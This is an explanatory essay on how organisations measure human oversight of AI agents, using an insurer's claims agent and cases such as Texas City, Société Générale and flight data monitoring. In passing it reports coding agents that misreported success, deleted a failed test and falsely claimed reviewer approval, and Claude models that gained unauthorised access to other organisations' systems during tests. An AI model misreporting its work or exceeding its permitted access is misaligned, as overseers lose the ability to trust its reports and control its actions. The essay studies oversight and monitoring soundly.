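| Comprehension audit | Expert auditors' preparation and the team's time | Days or weeks | Whether the work is correct, since people can understand a bad decision |

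Planted tests work well for the insurer's payments, because there are many similar drafts and someone can say in advance which are wrong. They are less useful for a one-off decision, such as a redesign of the claims agent, because there is no queue to hide an error in. An audit is worth the effort for a decision like that, since a misunderstanding could affect every later claim.

A retrospective recheck of random cases can also show whether the planted errors are a good test. If handlers catch 90% of planted errors but the recheck finds that half of the real errors got through, the planted ones are probably too easy or of the wrong kind. If handlers miss many planted errors but the recheck finds almost nothing wrong, the agent may be making so few mistakes that the review adds little. The insurer could then reasonably review fewer drafts, but more carefully.

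All three tests can do harm if managers use them against individuals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, but warn that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may start working to raise their scores. They suggest responding to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining.

### Whether overseeing AI wears down the overseer

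Mitchell and colleagues make a more worrying claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation. When a machine does most of the work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, yet still has to take over when something unusual happens. A claims handler who only approves an agent's figures would likewise slowly lose the ability to price a repair, and so to notice a bad figure.

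Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of the text and showed weaker connectivity between areas of the brain. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These studies are relevant to new handlers, who may never learn to price a repair if the agent always does it first, but they don't show that experienced handlers lose the skill.

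Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose work the paper also cites, studied supervision more directly. They found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described or that code was correct because it passed its tests. This shows how people supervise agents, but not that they used to do it better. Mitchell and colleagues' case for a lasting decline therefore remains a plausible inference from related research. To establish it, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

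They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. That is a real difference, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

They also describe how weak reviews could make the AI worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could favour that kind of output, which is even harder to review critically. An insurer that passes its approval data back to the supplier should therefore include the results of planted tests and rechecks, so the supplier can tell a sound approval from a careless one.

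Following one of the paper's suggestions, the insurer could hide the agent's figure on some drafts until the second handler has entered their own. This could help protect the handlers' skills and test their reviews. The handler has to look at the photographs, and the agent's number can't influence the estimate. Over time, the insurer would collect a record of how well its handlers price repairs unaided. These reviews take longer than ordinary ones, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

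Such a record could also help separate fatigue from a loss of skill, which need different remedies. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% happened within a session, so it can't be evidence of skills fading over months. If the insurer's handlers catch 70% of planted errors on Monday morning and 40% on Friday afternoon, shorter review shifts may be enough. If the Monday figure falls from 70% to 50% over a year, with errors of the same difficulty, rest won't fix it. The insurer could then have half of the handlers settle some claims each week without the agent, and see whether their results decline less than the other half's.

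## The risk of measuring what is easy to log

Somebody at the insurer needs days to prepare a planted test, while the software can count missing reviewers every night for almost nothing. The cheap number is more likely to reach the dashboard, and from there a manager's appraisal. The argument that this can do real damage has three premises:

1. A dashboard shows only what somebody logs.
2. The worst failures often leave no distinctive entry in the log.
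3. People whose managers judge them by a number come to serve the number.

If all three are true, the figures on a dashboard can improve while the controls behind it get worse, because the third means that staff move their effort from work that nobody logs to work that appears on a chart. The first two alone would only make the dashboard incomplete.

Suppose 1,000 drafts need a second check in a month and 50 of them are wrong. Handlers skip 30 of the checks and catch 80% of the errors in the other 970 drafts, so about 11 errors get through. The insurer then ties the team's bonus to having no missing reviews. To reach zero, the handlers start clearing the whole queue in one go before each payment run, and catch only 40% of the errors. The share of missing reviews falls from 3% to zero, while the number of errors that get through rises from about 11 to 30.

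The insurer could gain little from this bonus, because careful reviews of the 30 skipped drafts would have caught only about one more error a month. A drop in the handlers' catch rate from 80% to just below 77.6% would have been enough to cancel that gain, and a count of missing reviews can't detect such a drop.

### Whether more logging would help

The first premise is clearly true, but an organisation can reply that it will log more. AI makes this easier. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, including intermediate reasoning, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with a person.

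Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents is a good test of this reply, because the company had hundreds of millions of transcripts to look through. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the search missed a further set that also had access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

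Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million (about 2%) that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The wider search worked, which partly supports the objection. But the fourth incident had been on record for seven months, so more logging wouldn't have revealed it sooner. Anthropic had limited its first search to tests it believed could have had internet access, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests were connected.

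The insurer can't log everything it would like to know. Recording the handlers' screens and even their eye movements would seriously damage trust and privacy, and still wouldn't show whether anyone had thought about the price of a door.

### Failures without an entry of their own

A safeguard that has stopped working may produce no record at all. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The disclosure led to a worse retrospective rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A chart of blocked requests is little help in such a case, because the number of blocks falls both when fewer people try something dangerous and when the classifier isn't checking.

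Other failures are logged but look like successes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%, or roughly 170. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted a test it failed to convert. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A dashboard that takes approvals from the agent's own summary will count those reviews as done.

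In the case of the deleted test, however, the agent's reasoning mentioned the deletion, so anyone who read that far in the log would have seen it. Counting the tests before and after the session would also have revealed it. The main reply to the second premise is that one indicator may show a failure that another misses. Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together for this reason. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

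Combining indicators helps more when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the insurer has three indicators, each of which would detect half of all nominal reviews. If their failures are independent, only one nominal review in eight goes undetected. But if the three are review time, whether the reviewer opened the photographs, and whether they left a comment, a handler can satisfy all of them by opening the photographs, waiting a minute and typing "looks fine". Three indicators are then hardly better than one. The insurer would do better to combine one of them with evidence that the handler doesn't produce, such as a planted test.

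### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and surrogation

The third premise has a long history in economics and psychology. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, whose past relationship with interest rates became a poor guide once the authorities relied on it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

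At the insurer, handlers who keep the photographs open longer probably catch more errors, as long as nobody is judging them on the time. If the insurer starts rewarding long opening times, handlers can leave the photographs on the screen while they do something else, so the times go up and no longer indicate who is careful.

This can also happen when everyone is honest, and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant included such cases when they sorted the variants of Goodhart's law in 2018. For instance, a measure may track its goal only within the usual range. A five-minute review may be better than a one-minute review, but a 40-minute review could mean that the handler is stuck. Choosing the month's best scorer also tends to mean choosing someone who was lucky.

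The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, now known as Campbell's law, in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, which he thought had mainly led police to record fewer crimes and classify them as less serious. Police in Washington, D.C., began valuing more stolen goods at under $50, the threshold at which a theft counted towards the headline figures. A handler who splits €1,900 into two payments of €950 is also keeping each amount below a threshold.

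Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for treating a measure as if it were the goal, which can happen without anyone cheating. A claims manager who at first wanted sound payments may, after a year of monthly charts, sincerely believe that a zero in the missing-review column is the same thing as sound payments.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested this in an experiment published in 2012 as *Lost in Translation*. Participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those paid on a single measure of the strategy were more inclined to treat that measure as the strategy itself than those paid on several. The result supports the third premise and the idea of combining indicators, but a short role-play can't show how strong the effect would be after years in a real job. In a later experiment, the same researchers found less surrogation among participants who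 had helped choose the strategy, which is a reason for the insurer to involve handlers in deciding what the second check is for.

The usual objection to the third premise is that the harm comes from rewards, not measurement. If nobody's pay or reputation depends on the number of missing reviews, a handler has little reason to fake one. Economic theory gives this some support. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a fixed salary may work better. The insurer could therefore use its indicators to repair controls but not to appraise staff.

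### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in 2007. So did an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which BP had set up at the CSB's urging.

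Before the explosion, the refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, cuts and strained backs. The CSB concluded that relying on this rate had given BP a false picture of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. There had been warnings, including the deaths of three workers at the refinery in 2004 and, by the CSB's count, 23 deaths there in the 30 years before the disaster. The Baker panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that the company had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, and that other companies had done the same.

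The refinery's bonus scheme was part of the problem. According to the CSB, costs counted for half of the score and safety for a tenth. The only safety measure in the period before the explosion was the rate of recordable injuries, so a manager could earn the safety part of the bonus while neglecting the maintenance of equipment such as pressure valves.

More records wouldn't necessarily have helped. The CSB also described a "check the box" mentality in which staff signed off on safety requirements they hadn't met, so a dashboard of completed checks would have shown no problem.

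The tower had a similar problem on a small scale. Its level gauge could measure only the bottom few feet of the 170-foot column. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge read 78% and falling, although the liquid had reached about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to go off. The operators had a precise reading, but it was meaningless because the liquid was far above the gauge's range.

Injury rates contributed to the explosion by making it easier for managers to believe that the refinery was safe. The investigators also blamed worn-out equipment, years of cost-cutting, tired operators and work trailers placed close to the unit.

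The CSB recommended an industry standard for process safety indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) published one in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It arranges indicators in four tiers, a structure the insurer could copy.

| Tier | At a refinery | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of dangerous material with serious consequences | Wrong payments above €10,000 |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Smaller wrong payments |
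| 3 | Demands on safety systems, such as a relief valve opening | Wrong drafts that only the payment block stopped |
| 4 | Management of the controls, such as overdue inspections | Overdue bypasses, out-of-date training |

Under the standard, the first two tiers are intended for public reporting and the other two mainly for use inside the company. The lower tiers matter because serious events are too rare to show a trend. A site that averages one Tier 1 event every five years has about an 82% chance of a year without one. If that rate doubles, the chance is still about 67%, so a year without a Tier 1 event is weak evidence that the site is safe. Tier 4 has far more data, but staff can more easily make its figures look better, for example by signing for an inspection they rushed.

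The older habit survived in other parts of the industry. The month API published the standard, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well, killing 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

### Rankings of staff by token use

In 2026 something similar happened with AI at several technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported in May that an employee at Meta had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used. Total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million per person. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Fortune (2026) had estimated in April that the top user's tokens could have cost more than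 $1.4 million, and reported that some employees kept AI agents working for hours to raise their totals. OpenAI also had a leaderboard.

Token use is a reasonable first indicator of whether staff have tried a new tool, and companies wanted to encourage them to find uses for it. But a pointless task can use as many tokens as a valuable one. By July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Meta and Amazon had dropped their rankings after employees set AI to work on useless tasks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly told staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Meta gave Fortune (2026) a different account of its own leaderboard, saying that the employee had taken it down by choice and that the company had not asked for this.

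These cases test the objection that harm depends on rewards. Amazon told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching it anyway. Meta's ranking began as one employee's project, but the company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for its best performers. Employees could easily conclude that ranking highly might help them. The objection is right that incentives matter, but their effect depends on the reward people expect. An insurer that promises to keep an indicator out of appraisals also has to avoid displaying a ranking of named employees.

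It is harder to say how much money the rankings wasted, because the reports do not separate useful runs from useless ones. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens, which Fortune attributed to the same trend. But a company can also exhaust its budget because its staff have found many good uses for AI.

Pointless runs can also distort governance indicators. If Maria's colleagues had the claims agent summarise old files overnight to climb a ranking, thousands of harmless database searches might go through the permission prompt or a stored rule. The refusal rate would fall, and the few searches that deserved attention would be harder to find.

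### What AI companies publish about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their own research AI carries out. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. Anthropic has also reported on its contributors' productivity, the resources they use and the company's ability to oversee and stop its agents. OpenAI's figures cover productivity, the pace of experiments, how researchers use coding agents, how often tasks succeed and how often a person has to intervene.

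These figures are useful, and few other companies publish anything comparable. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the figures measures whether staff understand the work. A person can supervise and approve a task, as the definition of "leads" requires, without being able to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither company has proposed a level at which any of the figures would trigger limits.

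The closest substitute is the rate of interventions, which is as ambiguous as an override rate. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention doesn't prove that anyone understood the work. A researcher may have read the code and found the flaw, or may only have noticed that the result looked wrong and told the agent to try again.

Some researchers have publicly described a loss of understanding. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of work done by models, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. His account alone can't show how common this is, but a company could find out by measuring how well its staff understand their work. Without that measure, it may see only the benefits of reading less code, because productivity and the pace of experiments go up when people skip a slow review.

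Anthropic does have a threshold for the overall risk from automating AI research, updated in its *Risk Report* (2026), but it has no corresponding threshold for human understanding. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

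A serious argument against drawing such lines comes from a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by Bodkin and colleagues. One respondent said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract danger behind it. This is close to Goodhart's law. If a laboratory had to pause whenever Claude led more than 30% of its work, people would soon dispute what counts as leading. A comprehension audit is harder to pass by changing a definition, though a team could still prepare for the questions it expects.

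Figures that are easy to collect can also differ greatly from what people want to measure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated how much the company's best internal model sped up their personal work, and their average answer for October was a factor of about 12. METR gave the polls little weight. Most of its team judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

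Both numbers could be right. If 55% of the work becomes 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.45 + \dfrac{0.55}{12}} \approx 2$$

The slow part might be waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which experiment to try next. An insurer that asks claims handlers how much faster the agent makes them will have the same problem, because their answers leave out the time a claim spends waiting for someone else.

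### METR's review of the monitoring evidence

Anthropic's August report also argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

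Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a monitoring record with few incidents is weak reassurance, because it could mean either that the models rarely misbehave or that the monitoring often misses it when they do. The insurer has the same difficulty, since a second check can stop working without anyone noticing when the agent makes few mistakes. If the low level of harm depends on the model, it may not last when the model changes.

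Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they assessed the company's account of its monitoring without testing the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither. Because it has an obvious interest in a favourable assessment, this makes the critical parts more credible.

METR had more access for its study of research speed, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Brinsa describes a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the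 private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had raised a related complaint. It found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A risk can be low even when the argument for that conclusion is weak, and a dashboard can easily show the low risk without showing that the argument is weak.

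Directors at the insurer are in much the same position as the public. They see "2.7% of reviews missing" on a slide, while the claims team knows which drafts were missing reviews. It would help to send the directors the percentage each month along with three or four full cases chosen at random by somebody outside the claims team.

### Pairing indicators

Organisations can limit these problems by pairing each indicator with another that would move differently if staff were trying to improve the figure rather than the work it measures. In the bonus example, the insurer could have shown the share of missing reviews next to the catch rate from planted tests. It would then have seen missing reviews fall from 3% to zero while the catch rate dropped from 80% to 40%.

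A good partner measure comes from a different source than the original, and the staff being measured shouldn't be able to change both. Rewarding staff for the partner measure recreates the original problem, since handlers paid for their planted-test scores will learn what planted errors look like. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring AI in use as still at an early stage, so the insurer should test any pairing on its own claims before relying on it. The insurer will probably get more value from two or three pairs that somebody looks into every month than from ten that nobody reads.

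| What the software logs | What it stands for | How it can mislead | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reviews with no reviewer on record | Whether the second check happens | Falls to zero if handlers approve drafts unread | Share of planted errors caught |
| Time between opening a draft and deciding | Care taken over the review | Rises when a screen stays open over lunch | Errors found when someone rechecks a random sample |
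| Overrides of the AI's drafts | Attention to the AI's mistakes | Can be the same for careful and careless reviewers | Share of drafts that were wrong before review |
| Refusals of permission prompts | How often the agent tries something risky | Leaves out prompts that users have switched off | Share of actions for which a person answered a prompt |
| Overdue bypasses | Control over exceptions | Stays at zero if nobody sets a time limit | Bypasses without a limit, and a scan of the settings in force |
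| Actions that a safeguard blocked | Danger prevented | Falls when the safeguard breaks | A harmless test action each day that the safeguard should block |
| Unapproved workflows found | Use of AI outside the rules | Is lowest where coverage is poor | An estimate of coverage and an anonymous staff survey |
| Tasks the agent reports as complete | Quality of the work | Includes tasks the agent failed and reported as done | A check of the output that doesn't use the agent's summary |
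| Interventions per task | Active supervision | Falls when the AI improves and when people stop looking | Interviews in which staff explain recent work unaided |
| Training courses completed | Reviewers' competence | Counts attendance, and skills fade | Handlers' own estimates before they see the agent's figure |
| Tokens used per person | Adoption of AI | Rises with pointless runs | A sample of runs, checked for whether anyone used the result |

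## What happens after a flag

Suppose the dashboard at Maria's insurer raises a flag because ten of last month's 100 drafts above €10,000 went to payment without a second check. Pairing that count with planted tests makes the count harder to fake, but some of next month's large payments will also go out unchecked unless somebody acts on the flag.

### From a flag to a change

The first step is triage, in which someone outside the claims team spends a few minutes checking whether the flag is genuine, whether it duplicates an open one, and whether anything has to stop today. In this case the reviews really are missing, and the bank can still hold two of the payments.

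The flag then goes to the control's owner, who may not be the person who skipped the checks. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly, and warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. If the checks lapsed because there weren't enough staff, a team leader who can't hire or reassign people shouldn't own the control.

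The deadline should depend on what could go wrong in the meantime, perhaps ten days for large payments and a month for windscreens. When it passes, the software should notify the owner's manager automatically, because an owner who is late has little reason to report it. The owner should escalate before the deadline if the explanation for a flag makes no sense to them.

Somebody then records a decision, such as repairing the control, changing the rule, accepting the risk until a stated date, or dismissing the flag as a false alarm. The entry should include who decided, why, and what evidence they looked at.

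The last step is to check that the fix worked. In its guidance for air traffic staff, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2016) expects corrective action plans to be tracked for both completion and effectiveness. If the insurer's owner appoints a third reviewer for large claims, the appointment completes the plan, but its effectiveness can only be judged from later drafts.

If reviews were still missing from 10% of drafts, the chance of finding none missing in the next 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so 29 clean drafts in a row are reasonable evidence of an improvement. However, dashboards tend to flag unlucky months, so 10% may be higher than the usual rate, and the next month will often look better even if nobody does anything. If the usual rate was 5%, the insurer needs 59 clean drafts in a row for the same confidence. At 2% it needs 149, which takes about six weeks at 100 large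 drafts a month.

### Measuring the handling of flags

The simplest indicators of this process are the age of the oldest open flag and the number of flags past their deadline. Both can look good if people close flags too easily, so the insurer also needs to know how each flag was closed.

Suppose an insurer closed 40 flags last quarter, 28 of them (70%) without action. Most of the 28 may have been false alarms, or the flags' owners may have dismissed them unread. Someone other than the owners could recheck ten of the 28, chosen at random. If nine turn out to have been caused by lost records, the insurer should repair its logging. If six were closed solely on an unchecked explanation from the handler whose work raised the flag, the owners are reviewing flags in name only. The dashboard should separately show the share of flags closed this way.

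If the owner closes a flag about motorcycle claims five times in a year, taking three days each time, the average closing time looks good, but the repeats show that the control is still broken. The insurer could count any flag that returns within 90 days of closure as a repeat and send it to a more senior owner. It shouldn't reward quick closure, for the same reason that it shouldn't pay a bonus for having no missing reviews.

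### Too many flags

Suppose two people at the insurer have six hours a day between them to review flags, and each flag takes 20 minutes to review properly. They can review 18 flags a day, but the dashboard raises 30, of which three point to a real problem. After 20 working days, 240 flags are waiting, which is 80 hours of work.

If a proper look recognises 90% of real problems and a hurried one recognises half, the insurer's options compare as follows.

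| Response | Flags examined per day | Minutes each | Real problems found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the rest wait | 18 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Hurry through all of them | 30 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Merge duplicates and drop the least useful, leaving 18 | 18 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Add four hours of staff time | 30 | 20 | 2.7 |

The third row assumes that the discarded flags include one in ten of the real problems. Even so, the team finds 50% more real problems than it would by letting flags queue. An insurer that can't pay for four more hours a day should therefore raise fewer flags and regularly check a sample of what it no longer flags.

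Eighteen flags a day is still too many for this team. Flags left over from a busy day carry over to the next, but the team can't use spare time on a quiet day to review flags that haven't arrived yet, so a queue builds up even when the average number of flags matches the team's capacity. Planning for 14 or 15 a day would leave some slack.

### The 74 alerts about Jérôme Kerviel

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built an unauthorised €49 billion bet on share indices. Closing it cost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden profits from 2007. He had hidden his positions with fictitious trades in the opposite direction, which he cancelled before anyone had to confirm them.

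Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, lists 74 alerts about Jérôme Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors counted as an alert any email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly. They linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

| Who handled the alerts | Alerts | Directly linked | Why the alerts went no further |
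|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk team | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring faults in recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and waited for the figure to return to normal |
| Middle office, which records and checks trades | 16 | 12 | Followed procedures that didn't require staff to verify his answers or tell a superior |
| Staff reconciling trading and accounting figures | 13 | 12 | Accepted his corrections, even improbable ones, and managers didn't react when told |
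| Other accounts staff | 13 | 6 | Accepted an explanation from operations or checked only that balances matched, except for one alert that exposed the fraud |
| Back office, which settles trades | 4 | 4 | Concentrated on clearing the discrepancy |
| Counterparty risk and trading support | 2 | 2 | Passed the alert on to someone who didn't try to understand his answer |
| Staff checking brokers' fees | 1 | 1 | Found the amount surprising, but had only to match it to invoices |

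The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedures. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that advised the bank's board, concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation for it was true. Kerviel could resolve a discrepancy by cancelling a trade and entering another.

No team saw much more than a third of the alerts, and Kerviel varied his fictitious trades so that he rarely dealt with the same people. The bank had no systematic procedure for combining alerts. A count by trader across all the teams would have been more useful than seven separate counts.

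Some alerts did reach Kerviel's managers. In October 2007 the market risk team emailed his desk to say it had exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million, and attached a file showing which shares had caused the breach. Two levels of management received copies, but Kerviel himself replied, and his direct manager didn't investigate.

In January 2008, staff at Société Générale closed an alert too early. On 7 January the counterparty risk team's daily dashboard showed an enormous exposure to a single trading partner, caused by eight fictitious trades. Staff suspected an error because the figure was so large. The next day an employee in trading support asked the trader, Jérôme Kerviel, to explain, and later admitted not understanding his answer. A colleague took over on 9 January and asked Kerviel to fix the problem. Kerviel cancelled the trades that evening, the alert disappeared from the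 dashboard, and on 10 January the risk team considered the problem closed.

The accounts department had received its data on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades. A week later its staff found the same eight trades while calculating how much capital the bank needed. They couldn't follow his explanations either, but they kept asking, brought in their managers and demanded documents. Kerviel changed his story and sent forged emails. A manager then suggested telephoning the supposed trading partner, and the call revealed that the trades were fictitious. An insurer should likewise keep a copy of the data behind each flag, and close a suspicious flag only after asking somebody independent, such as the garage.

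The bank made these counts itself, in hindsight. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (February 2008) had listed 75 alerts, so what counts as an alert is partly a matter of judgement. It's unclear how many alerts about honest traders the same staff handled. When inspectors later searched the bank's trading business for Kerviel's techniques and other warning signs, they had to examine 315 people and found nobody else using his methods.

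The bank's inspectors concluded that its managers hadn't known about the fraud, but Kerviel has always insisted that they had. Mediapart, a French news site, describes a later report that found it "barely plausible" that the managers hadn't known, given the number of alerts in 2007. French courts convicted Kerviel, but in 2016 an appeal court reduced the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

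The repairs had problems that a list of completed actions would not have shown. By the end of April 2008 the bank had an escalation procedure, but PwC found that some of its new reports flagged routine trades as well as unusual ones. In the bond and currency division, a backlog of unreconciled trades prevented staff from carrying out one new check. The bank had also begun a trial of biometric logins, but PwC found some of the cards lying in open areas.

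Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) acknowledged that the bank had been slow to make fixes its auditors had requested before the fraud. It called for formal quarterly reviews of the new programme, with PwC monitoring the work until mid-2009 and internal audit doing so afterwards.

### Flight data monitoring

Airlines handle flags about their pilots very differently. Aircraft recorders store speed, height, bank angle and often hundreds of other values, and software on the ground searches for any beyond a set limit, called exceedances. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) is the US guidance on such programmes. US airlines join voluntarily, as the FAA confirmed again in 2026, but European rules require flight data monitoring for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes.

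Each airline sets its limits from regulations, the aircraft's limitations and company procedures. One example in the guidance is a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. An event can have several levels, so an airline might just count the flights that bank beyond 45 degrees but investigate any that reach 60. Analysts then check that the event is real, since a faulty sensor or a legitimate switch to a parallel runway can produce one.

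The software removes anything that identifies the crew before analysts see the data. Only a gatekeeper, normally a pilot from the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew, and only for a limited time. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper usually calls the pilot. The aim is to learn what happened. A crew might explain that air traffic control had kept them too high for a normal descent.

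Under the regulation, the FAA doesn't use data from an approved programme to penalise pilots or their airline, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An agreement with the pilots' association, or a company policy, protects pilots from discipline by their employer. An FAA order, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), protects the information airlines share with the agency from public release.

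The airline must act on what it finds to keep this protection. Its plan must include procedures for corrective action, and it must tell the FAA what it is doing. If it does too little about a dangerous trend and doesn't respond to the agency, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection. Société Générale's managers faced no comparable penalty for ignoring an alert.

According to the guidance, combined data have proved more valuable than detailed data from single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the approach procedure is a more likely cause than the pilots.

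The evidence that flight-monitoring programmes prevent accidents is weaker than their reputation suggests. The FAA concluded that wide use could significantly reduce accidents, based on the experience of foreign airlines, studies it had sponsored and discussions with the industry. But it conceded that putting a value on the unknown number of accidents prevented is almost impossible. The effect is hard to measure because accidents are rare and airlines that monitor their flights may also be better run in other ways.

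In May 2014 a private jet crashed on take-off at Bedford, Massachusetts, with its flight controls locked, killing all seven people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the aircraft's recorder that the pilots had skipped a full check of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. Routine analysis of the recorder's data could have revealed this habit long before the crash, but someone would still have had to correct it.

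### What monitoring does to staff

An insurer that logs every review also monitors its claims handlers. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but they did find that it increased stress, whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

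In an earlier meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022), monitoring had small average correlations with stress (0.11), job satisfaction (−0.10) and performance (−0.01). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers.

An average effect near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out. In a 1995 experiment by John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb, monitoring raised the output of skilled participants on a data-entry task and lowered that of less skilled ones. Handlers checking a difficult claim, at least new ones, are more like the less skilled participants. Most of this research is also about monitoring people's performance, while the insurer wants to know whether its controls work. Handlers who are named on the chart may still think it measures their performance.

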